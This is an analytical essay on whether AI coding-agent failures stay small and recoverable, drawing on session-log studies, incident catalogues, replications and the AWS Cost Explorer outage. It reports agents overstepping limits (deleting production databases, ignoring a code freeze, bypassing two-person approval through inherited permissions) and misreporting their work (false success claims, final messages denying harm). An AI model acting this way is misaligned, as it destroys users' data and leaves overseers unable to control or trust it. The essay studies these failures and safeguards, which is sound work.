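# The case that AI agent failures are still bounded, recoverable and small

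## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands on a computer or calling online services. An ordinary chatbot only returns text. Programmers were the first to use agents at scale, and agents have deleted databases, wiped disks and knocked services offline during routine work. Some observers see these events as early signs of much worse failures. Others take the optimistic view that agent failures are still bounded, recoverable and small. They argue that people have lost hours of work or single databases, that ordinary engineering precautions catch or undo most failures, and that people fix the causes quickly.

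Whether the optimists are right depends on ordinary details of how software teams store and protect their work. An invented example introduces most of them.

### One deleted table

A small online bookshop keeps its orders in a database, which holds information in tables, like the sheets of a spreadsheet. The shop has two copies of everything: the live production system that customers use, and a development copy where the shop's only programmer tries things out. She asks an agent to delete a table of old test orders from the development copy. The agent finds a password for the production database in a settings file, connects to that database instead, and deletes the real orders at eleven in the morning.

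A model produces only text, so this one acted through a program called the harness, which carries out the commands in the model's output and may ask a person for approval first. The programmer had turned off the approval prompts because there were so many.

She has two kinds of saved history. Version control records successive changes to the shop's program code, so she can return any file to an earlier state, but it doesn't cover the orders. Those are in a backup, a separate copy of the data that the shop makes every night at two. Ten minutes after the deletion, a customer phones about a broken checkout page, and the programmer performs a rollback, which returns the database to its saved earlier state. This takes forty minutes. The backup lacks the nine hours of orders placed since two o'clock, so she spends the afternoon retyping them from the payment company's records. She recovers the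 orders, and the shop loses less than an hour of trade.

She cannot roll back the cancellation notices that the shop's mail program sent to sixty customers when the orders vanished. Those emails are an external effect, a result outside the system where the agent works, as a payment or a leaked password would be. She can only offer compensation, a second action that offsets the first, in this case an apology and a voucher. Then she takes the production password out of the settings file.

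### The five premises

The optimist's claim is that agent failures generally look like the bookshop's bad morning. Spelled out, that takes five premises:

1. **Size.** The losses are small: some hours of work, or one database.
2. **Reach.** The damage stays within one file, one project or at most one company.
3. **Detection.** Someone notices soon.
4. **Recovery.** Someone can restore the earlier state at a tolerable cost.
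5. **Repair.** People then fix the fault, so that it does not come back.

Each premise would fail if the story were slightly different. If the bookshop had kept its backup on the same server, behind the same password, the agent could have deleted both the database and the backup, and the prompt phone call would not have helped. If the shop had rented its database from a hosting company and the password had opened every client's database, the damage would have reached hundreds of firms. And if a second settings file holds the same password, the repair has not fixed the problem.

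The premises also depend on each other. Suppose the agent had changed the price in one order out of fifty instead of deleting the table. Nobody would phone to report a problem, and each night the backup program would copy the wrong prices along with the right ones. By the time an accountant found the discrepancy, the shop might have discarded its last good copy. Slow detection would then have prevented recovery, and a small error would have become a large one without another mistake by the agent.

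### The charge that the argument answers

When earlier chatbots failed, they produced wrong or offensive text, and a person usually had to act on that text before it had any consequence. Agents take many steps without a person involved. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the one important difference from earlier generative AI is that agents can act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says agent failures can do greater harm because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that errors can spread and grow where several agents interact. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of that report's chairs, says in the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that a chatbot has a human in the loop, while an agent can work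 on a problem for hours or days.

Optimists can accept all of this and still argue that limits on what an agent's password opens, backups, version history, and a person who reviews the result afterwards can keep its actions from causing a lasting loss. This moves much of the human check from before the action to after it. Checking afterwards is reasonable for a deleted file that can be restored, but it helps much less once an email has gone to sixty customers, so the argument is hardest to make for actions with external effects.

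The argument covers agents that go wrong while doing legitimate work. It doesn't apply to people who use agents to attack others, because attackers want to do a lot of damage and will look for companies that have no backups.

### Who makes the argument

It has no canonical text. Different people have put forward different parts, and some of them might not sign the whole.

The broadest source is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that people can control AI with methods engineers already know, including fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state; circuit breakers, which stop operations when some measure crosses a threshold; and "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. They also propose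 designing systems so that people can reverse any action that changes something. They expect market forces to drive the adoption of such controls because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their general strategy is resilience, which they define in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. That essay, however, is mostly about deliberate misuse.

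Narayanan and Kapoor support the case for recovery and repair by describing protections that designers can and should build, and by predicting that designers will want to build them. They do not report that current agents have these protections. They also concede an exception on reach, since an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophically widespread data loss. They consider such concentration the bigger problem, and recommend decentralisation partly for that reason.

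Narayanan and Kapoor's most direct comment on the deletions came a year later, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), which calls the viral accounts of wiped production databases "man bites dog" stories. They argue that such stories spread because the conduct behind them is irresponsible and unusual, and that each one teaches other programmers to be more careful. This is an argument about how rare the deletions are and what programmers learn from them, not about how much the victims lost. Inferring rarity from news coverage also has a weakness, because an event can drop out of the news by becoming common as well as by becoming rare. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to granting this when they call the lack of a way to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use of AI one of the most critical gaps in present data.

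Two studies bear on whether the failures are small. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classed 90.50% of the misalignments it found in real coding sessions as losses of effort or trust rather than irreversible system damage. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million of its customers' tool calls, the single actions that agents take through their tools. It found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is a low share but still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Neither figure measures harm. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and presumably somebody wanted most such emails sent. Claude itself classified Anthropic's sample, judging each action from its context, and Anthropic could not link the separate actions into whole sessions to see their combined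 effect. Anthropic describes its headline numbers as reassuring but warns that averages can hide the riskiest uses.

What "bounded" ought to mean is clearest in work on which Kapoor and Narayanan are co-authors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering the idea that a safe system keeps even its worst failure acceptable. Their safety score for an agent is

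safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

where a violation is a breach of a set rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. In simulated customer-service work they found that recent models broke fewer rules and that most violations were of low or moderate severity. But consider an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks, and another that commits a high-severity one in 1%. Both score 0.99. The scale also has a ceiling, so a wiped table and a ruined company could both count as 1. Rabanser and colleagues are alert to the general danger. They keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in it. The optimist's evidence on size is mostly about typical failures, and the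 engineering definition is about the worst one.

Working programmers tend to make this case by pointing to how failures get repaired. A developer's blog post, *AI didn't delete your database, you did*, responds to one of the viral deletions by asking why the company had a command that could erase its whole production database. The developer recalls a similar mistake from 2010, with no AI involved, in which a mistyped command deleted the main copy of a company's code. The lead developer restored it from version control while the managers were still panicking, and by evening the team had a script to prevent a repeat. The story supports the optimistic case because the team found the failure, recovered from it and fixed its cause within a day. But the viral incident involved data, which version control generally doesn't protect, whereas it protects code almost by design.

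The blogger Vanlightly observed that the agents behind two deletions in 2025 had failed to undo them, and concluded that builders must plan for remediation from the start. The recovery premise still holds, since it requires only that someone can restore the data. But that person has to be there, and must not rely on the agent's claim that the data is gone.

### Harm that occurred and harm shown to be possible

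In this argument, an incident is an event in which an agent's action caused real harm to someone. A demonstration doesn't count, because it shows only that harm was possible. Public monitors draw a similar line. For example, the OECD entry *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) labels the event an incident rather than a hazard because the deletion of a live database caused operational harm.

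In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue around this distinction. They compare two events from mid-2025. A coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, which is realized harm. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a customer who was harmed by it, so it counts as demonstrated capability. They found realized harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted.

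Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. That share mostly reflects how much security researchers publish, so it does not measure how often agents fail or how often their failures hurt someone. Research demonstrations and responsibly reported vulnerabilities make up 242 of the records, and only three of those involved realized harm, compared with 78 of the other 94. Leaving out the single most prolific research site raises the share to 31%. It is therefore fair to object both when a critic counts demonstrations as damage and when an optimist divides the damage by a total inflated by demonstrations. Setting aside everything that an attacker triggered or a researcher staged leaves 38 records, the ones closest to the bookshop example, and 34 of them involved realized harm.

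### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who accept the five premises often conflate three conclusions. The weakest is that the agent failures recorded so far have been mild. A stronger one is that they have been mild because safeguards are working. The strongest is a forecast that failures will stay mild.

If a thousand bookshops each ran an agent for a year and none reported losing more than a day's work, that would establish a mild record, provided the reports were complete. The safeguards might still have had nothing to do with it. Perhaps hardly any of the agents ever held a production password, in which case low exposure explains the result. Exposure means how much people use agents and how much authority they give them, and without it a count of failures can't be turned into a rate. To show that the safeguards helped, one would have to take the shops where an agent attempted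 something destructive and compare those that had backups and approval prompts with those that had neither.

Public records do not allow that comparison. In 390 of the 487 records in their full catalogue, Kumar and colleagues found nothing in the sources about how the protective controls performed, and they note that people seldom report controls that worked. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, but that figure does not measure how often a safeguard stopped a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review with making coding assistants usable despite their unreliability. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

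The forecast needs still more evidence, because exposure changes. If agents become half as likely to fail at each action but people have them take ten times as many actions, failures rise fivefold, and each failure may do more harm if the agents hold wider authority. Anthropic expects uses that combine high risk with high autonomy to become increasingly common. Mild failures at the bookshop are weak evidence about an agent with free access to a hospital's records or a bank's payments. One ruinous failure next month would prove the forecast wrong, though it would still be true that past failures were mild.

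Narayanan and Kapoor have an argument for the forecast that does not rest on extrapolation. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that organisations will not let a system near consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical ones, so its authority will grow only as fast as its proven reliability. If organisations behave this way, failures could stay mild even as agents take on weightier work. Data on how often people hand high-stakes tasks to poorly supervised agents would show whether they do, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this data is missing.

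## How large the damage usually is

Measuring how bad agent failures usually are requires a sample of ordinary work, including days when nothing notable happened. Tang and colleagues built one from 20,574 sessions, which are logged conversations between a programmer and a coding agent. The sessions come from 1,639 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In 14,789 of them, the programmers used SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with agents as text files, and published those files along with their code. The other 5,785 come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected sessions from programmers who opted in to public logging.

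### Counting complaints

Tang and colleagues counted a failure, which they call a misalignment, only when the programmer objected to it in the conversation. The agent might have broken an explicit instruction or misread what the programmer meant. The count excludes mistakes that the programmer silently fixed or never noticed, and unrequested actions that drew no complaint.

GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, read each session in full, because a complaint in the eighth message may only make sense next to an instruction in the third. It wrote up 29,896 candidate episodes with supporting quotations. The same model then checked whether the quotations supported each write-up and rejected nearly half of them, most often because the agent could have taken a supposedly skipped step outside the visible log. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts judged 200 of these and found 93% genuine. They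 also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated the coverage 1.77 out of 2.

The bar for an episode is fairly high. Baumann and colleagues found that users push back after roughly 46% of their prompts. Tang and colleagues found only about five episodes per hundred user messages in command-line sessions, most of which come from the collection Baumann and colleagues studied. Presumably much ordinary pushback is too slight to count as a breakdown.

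GPT-5.4 then graded each episode by the worst consequence visible in the log. The last two columns of the table separate agents built into a code editor, such as Cursor, from agents run from a command line, such as Claude Code.

| Severity | Meaning | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No harm, and the programmer did not act on the agent's output | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
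| Effort or trust | The programmer spent attention on misleading output, but the project did not change | 90.50% | 89.96% | 91.49% |
| Easily reversed | The change took effect, but a quick revert undoes it | 8.44% | 8.93% | 7.56% |
| Hard to reverse | Repair needs substantial rebuilding, or the damage is effectively permanent | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Unobservable | The log does not show the outcome | 0.91% | 1.01% | 0.72% |

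Most of these episodes are minor. In one, a programmer asked whether a web page could split its content into numbered pages. The agent built endless scrolling instead, and the programmer had to ask how to get to the next page.

Eleven episodes fall in the hard-to-reverse level, and in most of them the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the programmer had not yet saved to it. In the case Tang and colleagues describe most fully, a programmer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the settings of Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description, and the change replaced the user account store. The programmer said that this destroyed existing users' data and that the agent's next change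 would have deleted the store again.

Damage was more often hard to reverse when it reached outside the project. Of the roughly 1,040 damaging episodes that affected only the code the agent was working on, one was hard to reverse (about 0.1%). Of the roughly 49 that affected something outside the project, such as a deployed website or an online service, five were hard to reverse (about 10%). The counts of hard-to-reverse episodes are tiny, but they fit the distinction between a deleted file and an external effect.

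### How firm the severity figures are

GPT-5.4's severity grade matched the experts' agreed grade in 64 of 100 randomly chosen episodes. The experts themselves agreed with each other 71% of the time before discussing their grades. GPT-5.4 put 90.50% of all episodes at the effort-or-trust level, so most of the 36 mismatches are probably episodes it put at that level and the experts put at another. The true share at that level could therefore be well below 90.50%.

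The line between grades of damage can be unclear. In one published example, an agent certified that all ten parts of a task were complete and working, but the programmer then hit a database error because a column was missing. The episode is graded as affecting only effort or trust, although its description mentions a defect affecting production.

The expert check is almost no help for the rarest level, hard-to-reverse damage. If such episodes are as rare as reported, a random sample of 100 episodes has only about a 7% chance of containing one. Tang and colleagues also reran the procedure on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an episode had cost effort or had done easily reversed damage, and the hard-to-reverse share stayed below 2%. But Claude Opus 4.8 extracted 362 episodes from those sessions, so a share below 2% could still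 include up to seven hard-to-reverse episodes. Even a share twenty times the reported 0.07% would be below 2%.

The logs for 90.67% of the episodes do not show whether anyone fixed the problem. Many of these problems may have been fixed, because people tend to report a failure and then say nothing once the fix works. The missing information also means that a severity grade describes only what was visible when the conversation ended, and some damage takes longer to appear.

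*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a programmer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and gave no warning. The programmer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. A log of the original session would have contained no complaint, so Tang and colleagues' method would have recorded no failure.

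Security flaws can stay hidden in the same way. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner over their programmers' saved changes. "Vibe-coded" changes, where the agent writes the code, introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per thousand added lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Most of these may never hurt anyone. If one does, the loss will come long after the session and may be hard to trace to it.

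The sample also leans towards people who are willing to publish their working conversations. Tang and colleagues note that private projects and companies' internal use are underrepresented, and these presumably include most of the valuable production systems. Companies are also unlikely to publish transcripts of serious failures, such as the loss of a customer database.

None of this overturns the broad finding that when programmers complain about an agent, they have mostly lost time and patience. The count of 11 is much less certain, and it matters more to the premise that failures are small.

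### Editors, command lines and the trend

Programmers complained less often about command-line agents than about agents in editors (0.051 episodes per message against 0.132), and the mix of complaints differed. Violations of an explicit constraint made up 49% of command-line episodes and 32% of editor episodes, while faulty code made up 8% of command-line episodes and 23% of editor episodes. When command-line agents did damage, it was also more likely to reach further. About 31% of their damaging episodes affected other files in the project or the project's history, compared with 13% in editors, and 8% affected something outside the project, compared with 2% in editors.

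Tang and colleagues suggest that command-line agents have a wider range of actions, since they publish websites, alter version history and call online services. They warn against attributing the contrast to the interface alone, because the two groups also used different products for different tasks. The hard-to-reverse share is twice as high on the command line, but that comparison rests on about six episodes against five, which is too few to support a conclusion.

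The number of episodes per user message fell steadily between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted line drops by about 0.12 over the period, which is large compared with the averages above. Some of this drop may come from a change in the mix of sessions, because command-line sessions, which have a lower rate of complaints, are concentrated in the later months.

Over the same months, faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of the episodes, while violated constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share. Tang and colleagues found shifts in the same direction when they looked at editors and command lines separately. So the agents improved faster at programming than at staying within limits, and most of the damage that was hard to reverse came from crossing limits. However, because the total number of episodes fell, the number of violations and false reports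 may still have fallen too, and 11 cases over more than a year were too few to show whether the worst damage became rarer.

### Collections of trouble

The study by Al Hasan and Biswas found much more serious damage. They started with 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public user reports of software problems, from the trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety problems, leaving 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547 failures during legitimate work. The researchers graded 176 of the failures as high severity and 150 as critical, together nearly 60%. Data loss occurred in 170.

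Critical, the top grade on their five-point scale, means immediate and irreversible harm. Their examples are the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code and the $2,400 cloud bill. Most people would call neither a catastrophe, and the bill built up over six months rather than all at once. An optimist could accept all these grades and still say the losses were some weeks of work or a few thousand dollars.

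The deletion also shows how much a grade depends on circumstances. The user reported that an agent had removed 3,421 lines in an eight-hour session and compromised 23 days of development. If that code had been committed to version control the evening before, the user would have lost at most a day's work, and the same deletion could count as easily reversed on Tang and colleagues' scale. At least one of the 547 failures appears to be a near miss, in which an agent had planned to replace a working login system but had not yet done so.

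Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compiled a broader catalogue, which covers agents of every kind and draws on news stories, company statements and security disclosures. It supplies the cases for ROGUE-AI, their system for re-creating reported events offline. They collected 253 events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. After checking each against the most detailed source they could find, they corrected 76 records and found two that their sources contradicted. In one, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. They excluded those two and others, such as failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, which left 199 events.

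Only 72 of the 199 cases that Wang and colleagues call incidents caused harm in the wild. Of the rest, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 come from companies' tests of their own models, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports. Of the 72, 62 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

The catalogue does not rate severity, but some individual losses are known. An email assistant deleted more than 200 messages after it lost track of an instruction to suggest deletions without making them. A trading agent sent cryptocurrency to a stranger, apparently after a mix-up of units. Wang and colleagues value the loss at $441,000, while one news headline put it at $250,000.

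Events without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while events with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Some of the jump could come from companies that began to publish failures from their own tests, which account for 28 events. But even if all 28 had no attacker and date from 2026, the remaining 49 would still put the monthly rate at about four and a half times that of 2025.

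### Why the pictures differ

In the session logs, 0.07% of failures were hard to reverse, while 27% of those in the issue trackers were critical. "Hard to reverse" and "critical" do not mean quite the same thing, but that difference alone does not explain why one rate is about 400 times the other.

Most of the difference between session logs and public reports probably comes from who writes a report, and when. Session logs record ordinary use, so they include minor failures as well as serious ones. Hardly anyone files a public report because an agent built the wrong kind of scrolling, but someone who has lost three weeks of work may well file one.

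An example with invented reporting rates shows how strong this effect can be. Take 100,000 failures in the proportions Tang and colleagues found: about 70 hard to reverse, 8,440 easily reversed and 90,500 that cost only effort or trust. Suppose people publicly report half of the first kind, one in a hundred of the second and one in two thousand of the third. That produces about 35, 84 and 45 reports. About 21% of those reports would describe damage that was hard to reverse, compared with about 0.07% of all the failures.

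So the two studies can both be right. Al Hasan and Biswas say that issue trackers are skewed towards severe failures and that their data cannot show how likely a task is to fail. Wang and colleagues say that their catalogue probably overrepresents events that people like to write about, and Kumar and colleagues' registry has a similar limitation. The figure "nearly 60% high or critical" describes complaints that people filed and researchers then selected for being about safety, not coding with agents in general. Those 547 failures are only 3.3% of the issues that the researchers started with.

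*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a smaller record, is a case study of the failures one developer wrote down while working with agents. Six of the 118 failures (5.1%) were destructive or risky actions. The developer also searched 74 session transcripts from September and October 2026 for dangerous commands. Agents had issued 19 commands that delete a folder and everything in it, and a guard program had blocked 13 of them. People routinely use such commands to clear temporary files, so 19 attempts don't amount to 19 near-disasters. The record is useful because it gives the number of sessions in which an accident could have happened as well as the number of dangerous attempts.

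Catalogues and issue trackers count failures but not how often agents are used, so they can't show a failure rate. Al Hasan and Biswas tallied 47 failure labels in June 2025, 182 in August, 99 in October and 179 in December (one failure can carry several labels). The higher counts after June could mean that agents got worse, more people used them, or more people had learned where to report failures.

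Exposure to agent failures has grown because more people are using agents, and for more valuable work. Anthropic reported that the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a later analysis of about 400,000 of its customers' sessions, Anthropic also found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and that the estimated value of a typical task had risen by about 25% in seven months.

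The monthly number of events without an attacker in Wang and colleagues' catalogue rose about sevenfold from 2025 to 2026. If the use of agents grew tenfold over the same period, the rate of such events relative to use fell by nearly a third, but if use grew only threefold, the rate more than doubled. None of these studies measures the total use of agents across all companies, so the catalogue's growth is consistent with either a falling or a rising rate. The growth does weaken the argument that the harm is negligible because reports of it are scarce.

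### A rate for known hazards

Wang and colleagues supply one proper rate, though for unusual conditions. They rebuilt 96 of the reported events as 108 offline replications and ran current models in them. Nearly all of the replications have a matched control, a copy of the environment that lacks only the feature blamed in the original report. In the case of a Replit customer whose live database was deleted, that feature was software tests that used the same database as the live site. In the control, the tests used a temporary database. The models wiped the simulated production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

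Across all the replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. For events without an attacker, the range was 20% to 31%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could be tested on, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

These percentages are far above anything in the session logs because every one of these sessions contains a trap that had already caught an agent. They cannot stand in for the rate in ordinary work, but they supply half of it:

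chance of harm in a session = (chance that the session contains a hazard) × (chance of harm given the hazard).

Wang and colleagues estimated how often a hazard leads to harm. How often ordinary sessions contain a hazard is unknown and depends on how people set up their systems. If one session in a thousand contained one, and 20% to 31% of those sessions led to harm, then harm would occur in one session in 3,200 to 5,000. If one session in ten contained a hazard, harm would occur in one in 32 to 50.

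The hazard seems to matter much more than the choice of model. Differences between the replications account for 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models account for only 2%. So people could make the usual damage less common by removing hazards, such as production passwords in a settings file, without waiting for better models. They could also make it more common by giving the same models more authority in messier systems.

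The replications also suggest that the session logs may miss some harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Tang and colleagues' method counts harm only when the programmer objects, and a programmer who relies on such a message may not know there is anything to object to.

### Ten million sessions

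Tang and colleagues found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions. Because one session can contain several episodes, at most about one session in 1,870 was affected. That rate is reassuring for a single programmer. Someone who opens five sessions every working day would wait roughly a year and a half for such an episode, and it might be nothing worse than a botched software release. Across many programmers, though, even a low rate can produce many episodes.

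At a rate of one in 1,870, ten million sessions would contain about 5,300 hard-to-reverse events. The ten million is illustrative, not an estimate of actual use, though Anthropic's later analysis alone drew on 400,000 sessions.

The estimate of 5,300 is rough even if the sample is perfectly representative, because it rests on only 11 episodes. The usual 95% interval for such a count gives a range of about 2,700 to 9,600. Grading mistakes could move the estimate much further. If the hard-to-reverse share were 2%, the loose upper limit from the check with Claude Opus 4.8, the sample would contain about 320 such episodes instead of 11, and ten million sessions would contain up to about 157,000. Nothing suggests that the share is that high, but the check cannot rule out values not far below it.

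Not all of the 5,300 would ruin a company. The 11 episodes include the lost user accounts, but also a downgrade of software packages on a machine used to train a model, which is a nuisance. An average over 11 cases also does not show how bad the worst of several thousand would be, and a sample without a catastrophe only puts an upper limit on how common catastrophes are.

The numbers support the premise that the typical failure is small, making some extra work for a programmer and losing some of their trust. They don't show that serious damage is too rare to matter. Two of the 11 cases could each have made a viral story, and at the assumed scale there would be hundreds of times as many cases.

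## How permissions, review and interruption limit an error

Wang, Alam and colleagues replayed known accidents and found that the situation around an agent explained far more of the harm than the choice of model did. People shape that situation with ordinary safeguards, which a mistaken action reaches in roughly this order: the agent's credentials, the separation of test systems from production, the sandbox, a person's approval, review before release, and the stop command.

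In a separate study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how such safeguards break down. They picked 950 candidates from 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents and checked each against the news reports behind it. They kept 695 cases in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people who used or encountered it, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure.

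This catalogue defines agents broadly. In 453 of its cases a person took part at every step, and the examples given are mostly chatbots and voice assistants. In the other 242 the agent took the lead, which makes them closer to the case of the bookshop's deleted table. Like the other catalogues, this one can't give failure rates, but it shows how safeguards fail.

### Credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request. Its permissions limit what an error can affect. An agent whose credential only lets it read a database cannot delete the database, however badly it misreads its task and whether or not anyone is watching.

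Credentials usually fail as a safeguard because they grant more access than their holders realise. At the company PocketOS, an agent in the code editor Cursor was working on a staging system, a copy used to test changes. It used a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, that had been issued for managing domain names. As Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount, the token also allowed its user to delete production data. The agent deleted the production database and the backups of its storage volume in about nine seconds.

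Agents also gain broad access when they run under the identity of whoever starts them. Docker, a company that sells tools for isolating software, points out that the receiving system then cannot distinguish the agent's requests from those of an engineer with valid credentials. The remedy is to give the agent its own identity with narrower access, but this takes work because somebody has to predict what each task will need. An agent with too little access stops and asks for more. Anthropic found that about 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials or access. Each such request is a small temptation to hand over a credential that gives full access.

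### The Cost Explorer outage

The best-known failure of this kind happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in mid-December 2025. Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region (a group of data centres that AWS runs as a unit) in mainland China. The Financial Times made the outage public two months later, citing four people familiar with it.

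According to the newspaper's account, summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that there had been two such outages in recent months, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

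Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and called the outage an "extremely limited event". It said the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and said the claim of a second AWS outage was entirely false. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer had been using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected.

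Sources disagree even about the extent of the outage. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that it took down Cost Explorer for AWS's entire mainland China partition, which AWS runs separately from the rest of its cloud. AWS told TechRadar that the outage affected one of its two regions there. Both could be right, if customers in both regions depended on the one that failed.

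Both sides agree that an AI tool was involved, but Amazon calls this a coincidence and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. An engineer with the same role could indeed have deleted the environment, but an agent looking for a thorough fix may use excess permissions where an engineer would hesitate.

The number of safeguards that failed together matters more to the optimist's argument than who was to blame. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that production changes at AWS normally needed approval from two people, and that Kiro bypassed this requirement because it had inherited the engineer's permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it was not mandatory before for the route Kiro used.

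Layered safeguards multiply their protection only if they fail independently, which people often assume they do. Suppose a permission limit and a second reviewer each miss one dangerous action in ten. One in a hundred gets past both if the misses are independent, but as many as one in ten can if one faulty role disables both safeguards at once.

The outage still supports the view that failures are small and limited in reach, because it took down one cost-reporting tool for half a day. Presumably it stayed small because of what that role happened to have access to. The same mistake with a role that controlled a database service would have been more serious, and nothing in either account suggests that anything would have stopped it.

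### Test systems and sandboxes

Keeping test systems separate from production lets an agent make its mistakes on a copy. The separation fails when something connects the two. At PocketOS a token connected them, and in the Replit case the tests and the live site shared a database.

A team can also mistake an instruction to the agent for a barrier between the agent and production. The founder who lost a database to Replit's agent had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it several times. The agent could still write to the production system, so the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a ban in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against other requests. Configuring the database to reject changes from the agent would have enforced the freeze.

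A sandbox isolates a program from the rest of the computer. In Docker's version, the agent runs inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system and network. It can access only the project folder on the real computer. All its internet traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that blocks any destination not on an approved list. The proxy also holds the credentials and adds them to permitted requests, so the agent never has them and cannot leak them.

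In one case that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a single project's cache, and the agent deleted an entire drive partition. Inside an enclosure like Docker's, the same command could have destroyed no more than the project folder.

But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. Unsaved work in the project folder is still exposed. An agent that does more than write code also needs access to databases, mail or cloud services, and each connection brings back the problem of credentials.

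Docker argues that its sandbox would have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, but this assumes the engineer had set up a read-only credential and a short list of permitted destinations. Docker also notes that AWS, not the sandbox, enforces what an AWS credential can do, and Amazon blames the outage on a role with broader permissions than expected. The list of destinations might still have blocked the deletion, but only if it had been set up more carefully than the role.

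### A person's approval

The harness's approval prompts matter most for external effects, which nobody can undo afterwards.

Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, and many users do. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Those who keep the prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's figures don't measure how carefully people read, but research cited by Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that people whose job is to check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny.

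Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. That is a sensible way to work on software, since people can test code and undo changes.

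The interruption rate doesn't measure how many accidents users prevented. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't separate them from the rest.

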